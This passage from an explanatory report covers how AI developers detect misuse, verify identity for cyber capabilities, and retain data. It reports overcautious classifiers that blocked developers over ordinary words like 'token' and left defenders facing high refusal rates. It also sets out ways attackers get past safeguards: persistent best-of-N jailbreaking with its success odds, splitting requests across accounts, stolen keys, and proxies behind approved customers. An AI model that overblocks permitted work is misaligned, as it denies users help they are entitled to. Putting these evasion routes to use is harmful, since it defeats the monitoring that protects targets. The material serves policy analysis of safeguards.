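| 17 | About 1.3 to 1 |
| 20 | About 10 to 1 |

After one request, the odds that the account is malicious are still only about 2 in 100,000, so a developer that blocked it would almost certainly be blocking an honest customer. Twenty requests multiply the original odds by about a million, which makes the account probably malicious. A classifier that sees one request at a time can't combine this evidence, even if it scores every request correctly.

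Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, made the same point to Axios and other reporters. In her example, someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Looking at a series of requests also helps against jailbreaks that rely on persistence, in which an attacker keeps varying a request until one version gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites these jailbreaks, along with espionage and extortion campaigns, to justify storing traffic from the company's strongest models.

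Real accounts are harder to judge than the invented one because requests are rarely independent. Twenty questions about the same suspicious file amount to one piece of evidence. If an account's twenty requests count as only five independent ones, the odds of misuse are about 1 to 3,000, and the account is still almost certainly honest.

Security researchers are a bigger problem. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 accounts belong to professional testers who send the same requests as the one attacker. The signals then fit the testers as well as they fit the attacker, so even after a thousand requests, the odds that a suspicious account belongs to the attacker are no better than 1 to 100. Storing requests for longer cannot solve this. The developer needs other evidence, such as who the user is or whether the target's owner has given permission.

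Attackers can also keep the signals from accumulating. If they spread twenty requests over twenty accounts, each account shows only one, and the developer has to link the accounts to see the requests together. If they use a stolen API key, their requests may be a small part of a large and otherwise normal stream.

The arithmetic explains why examining a longer history of requests can help, but it doesn't measure how well a particular system works. A developer would also need to know how many attackers the system catches and how many honest customers it flags. Anthropic published neither figure in its GTG-1002 report, and a successful detection is little evidence of how many false alarms, if any, investigators had to rule out first.

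Checks on single requests are still useful. Guru and colleagues found that 560 of the 832 banned accounts, about two thirds, had used Claude to develop malware, and a request for ransomware can be clear enough to refuse immediately. Anthropic has since added real-time blocking of such requests to its most capable models. Only 54 accounts had used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, but those accounts had above-average risk scores. Guru and colleagues concluded that Anthropic also needed ways to detect automated operations with many steps.

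### Clio and analysis in aggregate

Companies can look for patterns without having employees read everyone's conversations. In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that uses an AI model to summarise conversations, groups similar ones and shows analysts the groups. An analyst might notice a group about hiding malware from antivirus software without having read any of the conversations in it.

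Anthropic has used Clio for enforcement as well as research, and credits it with finding a Russian-speaking developer who used Claude to write malware that could avoid detection. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malicious code, within two hours of Claude producing them. The developer had used Claude's chat app, its API and Claude Code, so anyone looking at one product would have seen only part of the activity.

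This kind of analysis protects privacy by limiting what people read. To compare conversations, the company still has to keep something from each one, whether that is the full text, a summary or a numerical representation. To act on what it finds, it also needs to be able to trace a group of conversations to an account.

A provider could try to do this under ZDR by summarising each request on arrival and discarding the original. Its contracts might not allow that if they treated the summary as customer content. The summary would also contain only what seemed relevant when the system wrote it. If investigators later learned that a file name or web address belonged to an attacker, they could search full conversations for it, but a summary might have left it out.

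Guru and colleagues also worked from summaries. Anthropic wrote one for each of the 832 accounts, and the researchers extracted 13,873 observations from them. These were enough to compare attackers' methods over a year, but to write the summaries, Anthropic needed a detailed view of what each account had done.

### Misuse outside the record

Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts in their study from a larger number of banned accounts because Anthropic knew enough about them to classify their methods. An attacker whose traffic Anthropic had not stored would have been less likely to be included, and one it never detected could not appear at all. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

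Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group seeking secrecy would probably have built its own system rather than use Claude, where a well-resourced security team was likely to notice it. She suspected that GTG-1002 wanted to be seen. If she is right, the case that did most to make cross-request detection look necessary may be atypical, because the attackers were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

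These cases can't show how much misuse takes place under ZDR, because they come from traffic that Anthropic could examine. The rate might be lower than elsewhere, since providers approve ZDR customers individually and many are hospitals, banks or other organisations that supervise their staff. It might be higher if attackers look for accounts that leave less evidence. The approval process is a poor guide to the risk of misuse when keys are stolen, because the thief gets the customer's privacy settings along with its access.

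Developers could narrow the gap somewhat by publishing how often their real-time classifiers flag traffic with and without ZDR. The comparison would cover only misuse visible in a single request, so both figures could miss a campaign split across many requests, as GTG-1002's was.

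## February to May 2026: verified identity as a condition of cyber capabilities

A professional tester and a criminal can send a model the same requests, and storing more of their traffic may not be enough to tell them apart. OpenAI began to use identity as additional evidence on 5 February 2026, when *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced a pilot programme in which people who verified their identity could do security work with fewer interruptions. OpenAI gave the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or from someone who wants to attack a system that runs it.

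The programme started alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for OpenAI's coding tool Codex. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity on its own risk scale. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks and was taking a precautionary approach.

### Rerouting and verification

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used real-time classifiers for less obvious cases. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page of the Codex documentation, the company sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber skills. Affected users could get the newer model back by joining Trusted Access. Flagged API customers got an error message instead, which might stop their products from working.

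Like other real-time checks, rerouting needs no stored conversations. It is also milder than a refusal, because a developer whom the classifier flags by mistake can keep working on the older model. An attacker is also limited to that model's capabilities.

But users may not notice the switch. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, a paying user reported on 12 February that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user turned on logging and found GPT-5.2 named in the responses. OpenAI was still adding notices to its products at the time.

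Individuals verified their identity on a dedicated web page. One user in the forum thread *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud* said this required government ID and a "selfie" video. Companies could request access for a whole team through their OpenAI representative, so OpenAI relied on employers to know their own staff. Approval eased the checks on dual-use work, which can serve defence or attack, but it did not permit stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission.

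### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published on 14 April, announced that trusted access would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks. It could, for example, examine compiled software for malware without the source code. OpenAI wanted to base access on objective criteria, such as the "know your customer" checks that banks use, because it didn't think it should decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves".

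OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, shows how a user's level of access changed the responses to prompts. The first prompt asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. With default access, either GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions, or the classifier stopped the chat. With Trusted Access, the model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

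The second prompt asked for a test of the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to attack the site and tried it on a local test server. The printed prompt doesn't show who owned the website, so OpenAI had to rely on what it knew about the customer and on the customer's promise to test only authorised systems. OpenAI also said GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, rather than more capable, so whether a user was approved mattered more here than the choice of model.

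In August, OpenAI divided access under Daybreak, its wider programme for cyber defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work with general models, such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds the specialised cyber models for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. By late November, only organisations could apply for Red, and GPT-6 Cyber required further approval.

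According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. In both tiers, approval has no effect until an administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects, and it must also be turned on for each request. A company's ordinary traffic therefore stays under the standard checks.

### Why approval does not include zero data retention

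An identity check takes place before the customer uses the access, so it cannot show how they use it. Approval also relaxes the real-time checks, which lets the customer obtain exploits that OpenAI would refuse to others. If OpenAI also stored no content for that customer, it would have no text from which to judge whether a flagged exploit was part of an authorised test.

In April, OpenAI warned that permissive models might come with limits on "no-visibility uses" such as ZDR. It was especially cautious about third-party platforms, where it might know less about the user, the user's systems and the purpose of a request.

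The terms do not ban the combination outright. In June, OpenAI wrote that Trusted Access did not grant ZDR "by default" and that customers had to arrange the two separately. By late November, a ZDR project could use GPT-6 Cyber if the customer had set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's monitoring system for such projects. OpenAI had also made some Daybreak models available on Amazon Bedrock.

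### The ban on passing access on

OpenAI approves customers for their own security work. Customers may not resell the access, build it into a product or use it to forward outsiders' requests (proxying).

If the software company from the earlier example got approval and enabled the access for its coding assistant, every user of the assistant would get fewer refusals, including people whose identities nobody had checked. OpenAI would see only requests from an approved customer. With one successful application, a reseller or gateway could open the same access to thousands of unverified people.

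OpenAI has made this rule easier to follow. In June, it told customers to reserve a separate organisation or workspace for Trusted Access that did not also serve their own customers. By November, they could use an existing organisation if they restricted Daybreak to internal projects. A partner programme allows approved exceptions. OpenAI helps partners build and validate their products, including the safeguards, before launching them to customers.

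A customer who breaks the rule is harder to catch. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from internet addresses that the customer has registered. This blocks an outsider who calls the model directly, but not one who goes through a proxy inside the customer's network, because the proxy's requests would come from a registered address. Stored prompts might reveal the proxy, for instance if one small team seemed to be working on the code of dozens of unrelated companies. Under ZDR, OpenAI would have to infer that a proxy was in use from the volume and timing of requests or from whatever its classifiers flagged.

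### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic opened a similar programme around the release of Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) described a security researcher whom Claude's safeguards blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours.

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, in its July version, separated two kinds of blocked work. Approval could lift the block on dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Approved users still could not get help with work that has almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware. By October, Anthropic had replaced the programme's single level of access with three:

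| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, validating vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

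According to Anthropic, individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must also show evidence such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs at least two certified testers, evidence of recent client work and a business registration at least a year old, which prevents someone from applying with a newly registered shell company.

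Anthropic also considers the risk that, after it approves access, someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to share them. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Anthropic has been stricter than OpenAI about retention. The application form in its *Cyber Use Case* at first excluded organisations with ZDR. By July, these organisations could join by setting up a separate workspace with retention. From October, Anthropic also allowed ZDR within the programme for organisations that already had an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. By December, it had limited this exception to internal use.

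Anthropic's rules for passing access to others depend on how much control the outsiders get. With separate approval, a security firm can run Claude itself and give its clients reports that its staff have reviewed. A company can also apply to sell a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but only if data retention is on. Products that let customers write their own prompts were still ineligible in December. Anthropic can remove a company from the programme for serving customers without approval.

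### Verified access on a cloud platform

On a cloud platform, Anthropic verifies the customer, while another company may run the model and hold the records. Google Cloud links verification to record-keeping through a project setting called `advanced_ai_enabled`. According to Google Cloud, Claude Opus 4.7 and later and Claude Sonnet 5 and later normally fall outside its special terms for advanced models. If a customer turns the setting on to use the Cyber Verification Program, Google logs all of the project's prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and both Google and the model's developer may analyse them with automated tools.

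After linking its Google project to its Anthropic account, the customer turns on its approved tier, accepts Google's extra terms and enables data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses. A bank could run a customer service assistant on Claude in one project under Google's ordinary rules and give its security team a second project with verified access and full logging.

On Bedrock, by contrast, Anthropic opens the programme only to customers with a retention exemption. Bedrock does not yet support human review of safety flags, and Anthropic has already agreed to serve these customers without it. For now, even a Bedrock customer willing to let Anthropic store everything cannot join without an exemption it may not otherwise want.

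### End-user identifiers

Most people who use a model through another company's product will never join a verification programme. If that company sends safety identifiers, OpenAI can still suspend a single user without cutting off the whole organisation. OpenAI says human review and warnings come first. It may also limit a single identifier under ZDR, although a reviewer would then have little to read.

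Identifiers help only if the customer assigns them consistently. If a company sends one identifier for everybody, OpenAI cannot tell that company's users apart. If it creates a new one for every session, a returning user looks new, and OpenAI cannot combine weak signals from different sessions. Companies that hash e-mail addresses differently also give the same person unrelated identifiers, so the identifiers do not link an attacker's record on one product to their activity on another.

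Hashing does not make the user completely anonymous either. Anyone who knows the hashing method and has a list of e-mail addresses can hash the list and look for matches, unless the customer has mixed in a secret value.

On some third-party platforms, such as coding tools, a user can ask for a link that connects their profile there to an Anthropic account. Anthropic handles the verification, so the platform doesn't have to judge the user's security credentials. The approved tier then applies on that platform.

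### Wrongly flagged developers

Developers complained about the checks almost immediately. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user accused the company of "false triggers about cybersecurity" that locked people out of a model they had been using. The user who described the ID check objected that paying $2,400 a year was apparently not enough.

The complaints continued after the launch. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collects cases that developers reported on GitHub, where OpenAI publishes the Codex code. In April, OpenAI's system flagged one developer for routine changes to a user interface and another for work on a machine learning competition. OpenAI staff replied to the first developer, "Thanks for reporting. This will help us tune our classifier."

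In August, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) still described reports from developers that words common in ordinary software, such as "token", "secrets" and "scan", set off the classifier. The developers inferred the cause from their own sessions, so the list of words may be wrong. They also reported that one flag could affect later, unrelated sessions on the same account. OpenAI had said in the spring that it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases.

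OpenAI expected the measures to affect only a very small portion of traffic. The complaints don't show whether it was right, because they don't show how many developers had no trouble. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cyber defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, not just OpenAI's. Approved users can still be blocked. If they think a block is a mistake, OpenAI asks them to send the exact message, the request ID and a redacted description of the task. For a ZDR customer, that description may be the only account of the content that OpenAI's support staff see.

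### What identity checks prevent and where they fail

Identity checks work best against people who depend on anonymous, disposable accounts. A criminal can replace a banned e-mail address in minutes, but not a passport or an established testing firm. People who have given their real name also risk prosecution if they misuse their access, which probably deters some of them.

The checks can also improve detection among unverified users. In a hypothetical case, 100 testers and one attacker all send the same suspicious requests. If 90 of the testers verify themselves and the attacker cannot, the odds that a suspicious unverified account belongs to the attacker rise from 1:100 to 1:10. The developer can then block all such accounts, although this also blocks ten honest testers. If the attacker is approved, however, the odds that a given verified account belongs to the attacker are 1:90, and the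 model refuses fewer of the attacker's requests.

An attacker can also avoid the check by using another model. In February, OpenAI expected that many cyber-capable models would soon be widely available, including open-weight ones, which people can download and run themselves. Verification can keep an attacker from using a company's strongest model, but not from using these alternatives.

An approved user's credentials are more valuable to a thief because they also give access to the reduced safeguards. Both companies have therefore tightened their login rules. Since June, OpenAI has required extra account security from individuals with access to its most permissive models. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, individual Daybreak accounts have needed hardware security keys since September.

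Anthropic limited API keys for Defense Access to seven days and planned to ban them in that tier from 15 December 2026. In an earlier case, criminals used one victim's key for three weeks. A seven-day limit would have shortened that period unless they could also steal each replacement key. These measures do much less against an intruder who already controls an approved employee's computer, since the requests then come from the right device and address.

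Dishonest employees can pass every identity check using their real identities. Anthropic asks organisations in its two upper tiers to attest that they carry out background checks, and it limits the number of users in those tiers. Defense Access has no default limit, and on Claude's Team plan it covers every user in the organisation. If a company with Defense Access on that plan employed one of the North Koreans who took remote programming jobs under false identities, the company's approval would cover that person too.

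Users can cause harm through carelessness. A tester might enter the wrong address, or an AI agent might follow a link from the approved system to one that belongs to somebody else. OpenAI advises customers to check each sensitive action against the agreed scope of the test, and to stop the agent if that check is unavailable. Trusted Access does not set these limits for them. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The applicant provides this confirmation, and the owner of a system that the team attacks by mistake has no part in it.

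## June 2026: Anthropic makes retention a condition of its strongest models

Identity checks apply only to customers who want fewer restrictions, but in June 2026 Anthropic made data retention a condition for everyone who used its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on general sale, while only approved partners could use Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, which took effect on 9 June, required prompts and answers from both models to be stored for 30 days on every platform. Customers with ZDR had to give it up wherever they wanted to use these models.

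### The covered-model rule

Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines a covered model as one whose capabilities "represent a substantial step up from prior generations" and create elevated risk if people misuse them. These capabilities include software engineering, scientific reasoning, cybersecurity and agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks largely on its own. Anthropic decides which models qualify. It refers to capability thresholds, but its definition includes no test score or other measure that customers could use to predict the next designation.

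Once Anthropic designates a model, the same conditions apply wherever customers can get it, or as Anthropic writes, "These policies follow the model." Before this rule, whether anyone stored a request depended mainly on the customer's contract and on the channel, such as Anthropic's own API or Bedrock. Under the new rule, a customer with ZDR in one workspace and retention in another could send the same question to Claude Opus from the first and to Fable 5 from the second, and only the Fable 5 request would still be stored the next day.

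Most individual users noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans and from its chat product for businesses. The rule affected organisations that had ZDR on Anthropic's API or in Claude Code, and those that used Claude without storage through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the retained data stayed with the platform operator.

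These organisations had to enable retention themselves. On Anthropic's API, they could do this for a single workspace (a section of an account with its own settings) and keep ZDR in the others. Microsoft's customers with ZDR needed a separate Azure subscription. Anthropic did not offer ZDR in any workspace with access to a covered model, so requests to older models from that workspace apparently lost it too.

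An organisation that did nothing kept its privacy settings but did not get the new model. Lutkus (2026) reports in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* that Anthropic's servers rejected Fable 5 requests from ZDR organisations, regardless of how the customer had configured its own software.

The choice could also affect companies that had no contract with Anthropic. To use Fable 5 in its coding assistant, the software company from the earlier example had to accept storage, and the bank engineer's suspicious file would then stay on a server for 30 days. If it had promised the bank that nobody would store the bank's files, it had to renegotiate or keep the bank on an older model.

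### Anthropic's argument for keeping the text

Anthropic described Mythos 5 as substantially more capable, with some capabilities useful for both benign and malicious purposes. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with extra safeguards. Anthropic thought these safeguards were good enough for general release, but it also wanted to look for patterns of misuse they might miss.

One such pattern is the persistent jailbreaking described earlier, also called best-of-N, which can take hundreds of variations of a prompt. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of *n* variations succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. A safeguard that stops 99% of single attempts would therefore usually fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

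This example supports storing prompts less strongly than it seems to. The safeguards would block about 297 of the 300 attempts, and a developer can notice that many blocks on one account by counting them, without storing any text. The developer does need the text to find the few prompts that worked, because no safeguard flagged them. The text also helps if the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts, because the developer can link the accounts by the similarity of their prompts.

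A count of blocks would help much less with Anthropic's other examples, espionage and extortion campaigns, because investigators need the text to warn the victims.

In August, Anthropic argued that retention also protects the customer. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of a 186-page document, someone who steals an API key can use it to attack the owner's systems, employees and customers. Anthropic said it had seen such attacks and had caught several of them only by looking across many requests. Customers probably find this the most persuasive reason for retention, because it concerns their own safety. The blog called the argument a standard one for keeping activity logs in any security programme.

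The argument supports keeping some record across requests better than it supports keeping every customer's full text for exactly 30 days. If an attacker waits five weeks between two steps of a plan, the log will never contain both at once unless a classifier flagged the earlier step. A hospital whose staff summarise patient notes also gives up as much privacy as a reseller with thousands of unknown users, although the hospital is much less likely to have an attacker among its users.

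### Who can read the stored text, and for how long

At the launch, Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the retained data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. Automated systems check the data for harmful content, and by default no employee can read it. If a system flags a conversation, Anthropic may let one of a small group of approved reviewers open it. Every access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't change or suppress. Lutkus adds that the reviewers' tools prevent them from exporting or downloading the text.

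Anthropic published a white paper on these controls, *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*. In July, Anthropic's help page referred readers to the paper for the threat model (the dangers to the stored data that the company had considered). By October, Anthropic had removed that reference.

The controls on the help page mostly address dangers from inside the company. Restricting access stops a curious employee from browsing conversations, and the log makes it hard for a reviewer to read one secretly. Eligible organisations can also add customer-managed keys, which are encryption keys the customer holds, so that someone who stole the stored files without the key could not read them. But Anthropic's software has to read the text to check it, so the keys cannot protect it from an attacker who takes over that software.

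These organisations can also get audit logs of access to their data. Customers without that option apparently have to trust Anthropic's own log of its staff's access. Lutkus was suspicious when Anthropic said it had "instituted" logging of human access, because the word implied that the company might not have tracked such access before. But Anthropic may have meant only that it had built a stricter log for the new store.

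Anthropic's descriptions of the deletion date differ. Its help page gives 30 days, while its list of covered models gives "at least 30 days" and makes exceptions for safety investigations and legal obligations. On the help page, an automated flag is enough to prevent deletion, which is a lower threshold than an investigation because software can flag a conversation before any person has looked at it.

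Flagged content can stay for up to two years, as Babu noted for Reuters on 10 June. This was already true under ZDR, so on Anthropic's own platform the new rule mainly affected traffic that nobody had flagged:

| Content | Models available with ZDR | Covered models |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged prompts and answers | Discarded after the response | 30 days |
| Content that automated systems flag | Up to two years | Up to two years |
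| Content under a legal duty of preservation | Only what Anthropic has already stored | Up to a month of ordinary traffic, plus flagged content, for as long as the duty lasts |

The amount of flagged content may still grow. With a month of traffic to compare, Anthropic's systems can flag a series of requests that each look harmless alone. Anthropic could then keep some text for two years that would have been deleted immediately under ZDR.

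At launch, Anthropic wrote that it would delete the data after 30 days "in almost all cases". It sets a two-year limit for flagged content. A user in lebovic's Hacker News thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, therefore went too far in reading "almost" to mean that Anthropic could keep data for as long as it wanted. The user also pointed out that for people who work with coding agents, "all traffic" amounts to practically their entire codebase. An agent reads many files to complete a task, so the stored prompts can contain far more than anyone typed.

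### Microsoft, ARC Prize and the cost to Anthropic

Microsoft sold Fable 5 to its customers almost immediately but kept it from its own employees. Warren reported in *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns*, a Verge article based on unnamed sources, that the model was missing from the menu in the internal version of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Employees could still choose every other Claude model, because those ran under ZDR. Microsoft's lawyers were examining the new terms and were mainly concerned about customer data and confidential information. Microsoft did not comment in time for publication.

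The restriction was a precaution during a legal review, and it was unclear whether the lawyers would approve the model. On 12 June, two days after Warren's report, the US government ordered Anthropic on national security grounds to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the retention rule was unchanged.

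The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI abstract reasoning tests for AI models, objected for a different reason. It keeps some of its questions secret because later models could score well from memory if the questions reached a developer's training data. It therefore requires ZDR agreements with every developer whose models it tests on its semi-private questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 and offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

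Anthropic had promised not to train on the stored data, but ARC Prize would have had to rely on that promise. ARC Prize's own rule is safer because a developer cannot misuse questions it no longer has. The foundation did test Anthropic's next major model, Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives verified scores from 24 July, including 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, the highest result at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compared the two Claude models on the same test, so someone had apparently scored Fable 5 by then, though ARC Prize may not have verified the result.

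Other outside evaluators could face the same problem, because many tests of AI models, including tests of dangerous capabilities, use secret questions. A retention rule without exceptions makes independent testing harder for the models that most need it.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reported that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 but gave no number, so it is hard to say how many customers Anthropic lost.

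Anthropic had expected customers to dislike the rule. In its August 2026 risk report, which Axios quoted, it also wrote that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". But it called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

Anthropic expected to lose sales over the rule, so it probably believes its own argument, at least in part. The passage also shows why one developer can hardly maintain such a rule alone. If a bank objects to storage and a rival sells a comparable model without it, the bank can switch, and Anthropic then loses the revenue and can no longer see the bank's traffic. Within a week of the risk report, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR on its most advanced models. At the start of September, Anthropic relaxed its own rule for eligible customers.

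### Objections to the rule

#### Existing contracts

Some customers had signed ZDR agreements before June and expected them to cover future models. DeepLearning.AI described the rule as a forced exception to those contracts. Anthropic answered that eligible customers could keep using earlier models under their existing settings and agreements. Still, the agreements became less valuable if they no longer covered the best models.

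The size of the reduction depended on how many later models Anthropic designated. ARC Prize would not have used its secret questions to test Opus 5 without a ZDR agreement, which suggests that ZDR customers could still get some new and very capable models.

Lutkus claimed that many organisations had used Fable 5 while wrongly believing that their ZDR setting applied. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that Anthropic's servers rejected requests made under that setting. It is more likely that employees wrongly believe ZDR applies because nobody told them an administrator had turned on retention for their workspace.

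#### Professional secrecy

Lutkus, an attorney, warned that storage matters to anyone bound by attorney-client privilege, US health privacy law or financial confidentiality. US lawyers also have a professional duty to understand the risks of the technology they use. Lutkus accepted that Anthropic's controls offered some protection but did not consider them equivalent to storing nothing.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, went further and wrote that storing proprietary data violates European data protection law, which is too sweeping. Storage is not unlawful in itself, and companies had used OpenAI's API with 30-day logs since 2023. The obstacles are often more specific. Anthropic learned from its customers that a company may have to notify all its clients and update its contracts when a new firm starts holding its data. For some companies,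 rules also limit who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and giving even one approved Anthropic reviewer access could break those rules.

Such a company could use Fable 5 for less sensitive work and an older model for the rest. A law firm, for example, might let its programmers use Fable 5 in one workspace and keep its litigators on Opus in another. This works when people decide which documents the model sees, but less well when an agent searches the company's files on its own, because it may open a confidential document that nobody meant to include.

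#### Thieves and courts

DeepLearning.AI pointed out that any stored text can be stolen or demanded by a court. The 30-day limit reduces the damage from theft, since someone who broke in once would get at most a month of ordinary traffic, plus older flagged content. Under ZDR, the thief would get only the flagged content and whatever the customer had saved through other features. The retained traffic can also protect customers, because it helps Anthropic notice when someone is using a stolen key.

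The time limit offers less protection against a court order, because Anthropic does not delete data that the law requires it to keep. A customer who gave up ZDR for Fable 5 also gave up the protection that OpenAI's ZDR customers had during the 2025 preservation order.

#### Anthropic's discretion

Anthropic decides which models the rule covers and what its systems flag, and a flag can lead to human review and two years of storage. DeepLearning.AI complained that businesses could not tell when Anthropic might change what it considers unsafe use. It preferred the approach of the large cloud companies, which it expected to leave customers' data alone unless a warrant or court order required otherwise.

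The comparison with cloud companies is less reassuring than the article suggests. Google can log prompts after a classifier flags suspicious activity, and Microsoft employees can review some flagged traffic, both without a court order. The article disclosed that Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, sits on Amazon's board.

Some secrecy about the criteria is hard to avoid, since an attacker who knew exactly what triggered a flag could avoid triggering it. An independent auditor could examine the criteria without publishing them and check whether reviewers open only the conversations they should. But when DeepLearning.AI compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer monitoring systems, neither company had published an independent audit of its system's design.

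### What the stored data has caught

Anthropic's September 2026 report on the misuse of Claude covered operations that the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that only one case, which involved illicit distillation, used Fable 5 or another Mythos-class model. In the others, the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which remained available under zero data retention.

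This is little evidence against the rule. Fable 5 had been on sale for only about two months of that period, and Anthropic said its safeguards greatly reduced the model's ability to do harmful cyber work. Attackers may also have avoided a model they knew would store their prompts. The result would be the same if attackers had used Fable 5 without Anthropic noticing, although storing prompts should make that less likely.

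The distillation case doesn't show that the rule was necessary either, since Anthropic had traced earlier copying mainly through metadata. Most accounts also didn't have ZDR, so Anthropic would have stored their traffic anyway. To show what the rule added, Anthropic would need a case in which a customer would otherwise have had ZDR and the misuse became visible only in the stored text. The closest published evidence is its statement about stolen keys, but that statement doesn't include the number of cases, the models involved or the customers' privacy settings.

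A failure at Anthropic better illustrates what stored text can do. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should have blocked dangerous biology requests were switched off for contractors who rated Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. According to ai.rud.is, the same setting also disabled the logging of classifier flags, so Anthropic had no list of suspicious conversations to review.

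Anthropic ran a newer classifier over the transcripts it had kept and found 62 suspicious conversations that were not part of authorised safety testing. None showed concerning misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company still raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

The case shows that once a safeguard has failed, stored text can be used to check what happened, a use Anthropic did not mention in its public argument. Anthropic could not have run this check under ZDR, and a 30-day log would have covered only the last month of a failure that lasted almost a year. Because the conversations were contractors' and not customers' confidential data, the case is not evidence about whether customers should have to accept storage.

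## June to autumn 2026: who holds the records on cloud platforms

Anthropic's covered-model rule requires traffic to be stored for 30 days on every platform. If a customer uses Claude Fable 5 through a cloud company, that company may keep the records instead of Anthropic, and Anthropic may never see them. The arrangements differ between Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Amazon's arrangement changed within three months.

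### Retention modes on Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock customers choose a retention mode, which limits what AWS may do with their prompts and answers. In June 2026, AWS offered three modes: `none`, `default` and `provider_data_share`. It later added `aws_review`.

| Mode, from strictest to most permissive | What the customer allows |
|---|---|
| `none` | AWS stores nothing and shares nothing |
| `default` | AWS may store traffic if the model's terms call for it, but the developer does not receive it |
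| `aws_review` | AWS may store traffic and its staff may review it, but the developer does not receive it |
| `provider_data_share` | In June, AWS could also pass traffic to the developer; by October, AWS treated this mode like `aws_review` |

A customer can set a mode for its whole account in one region or for a single project. A project set to `inherit` uses the account's mode, and an account set to `inherit` uses each model's default. If the software company from the earlier example set its account to `none` and one project to `aws_review`, its programmers could use Fable 5 only in that project.

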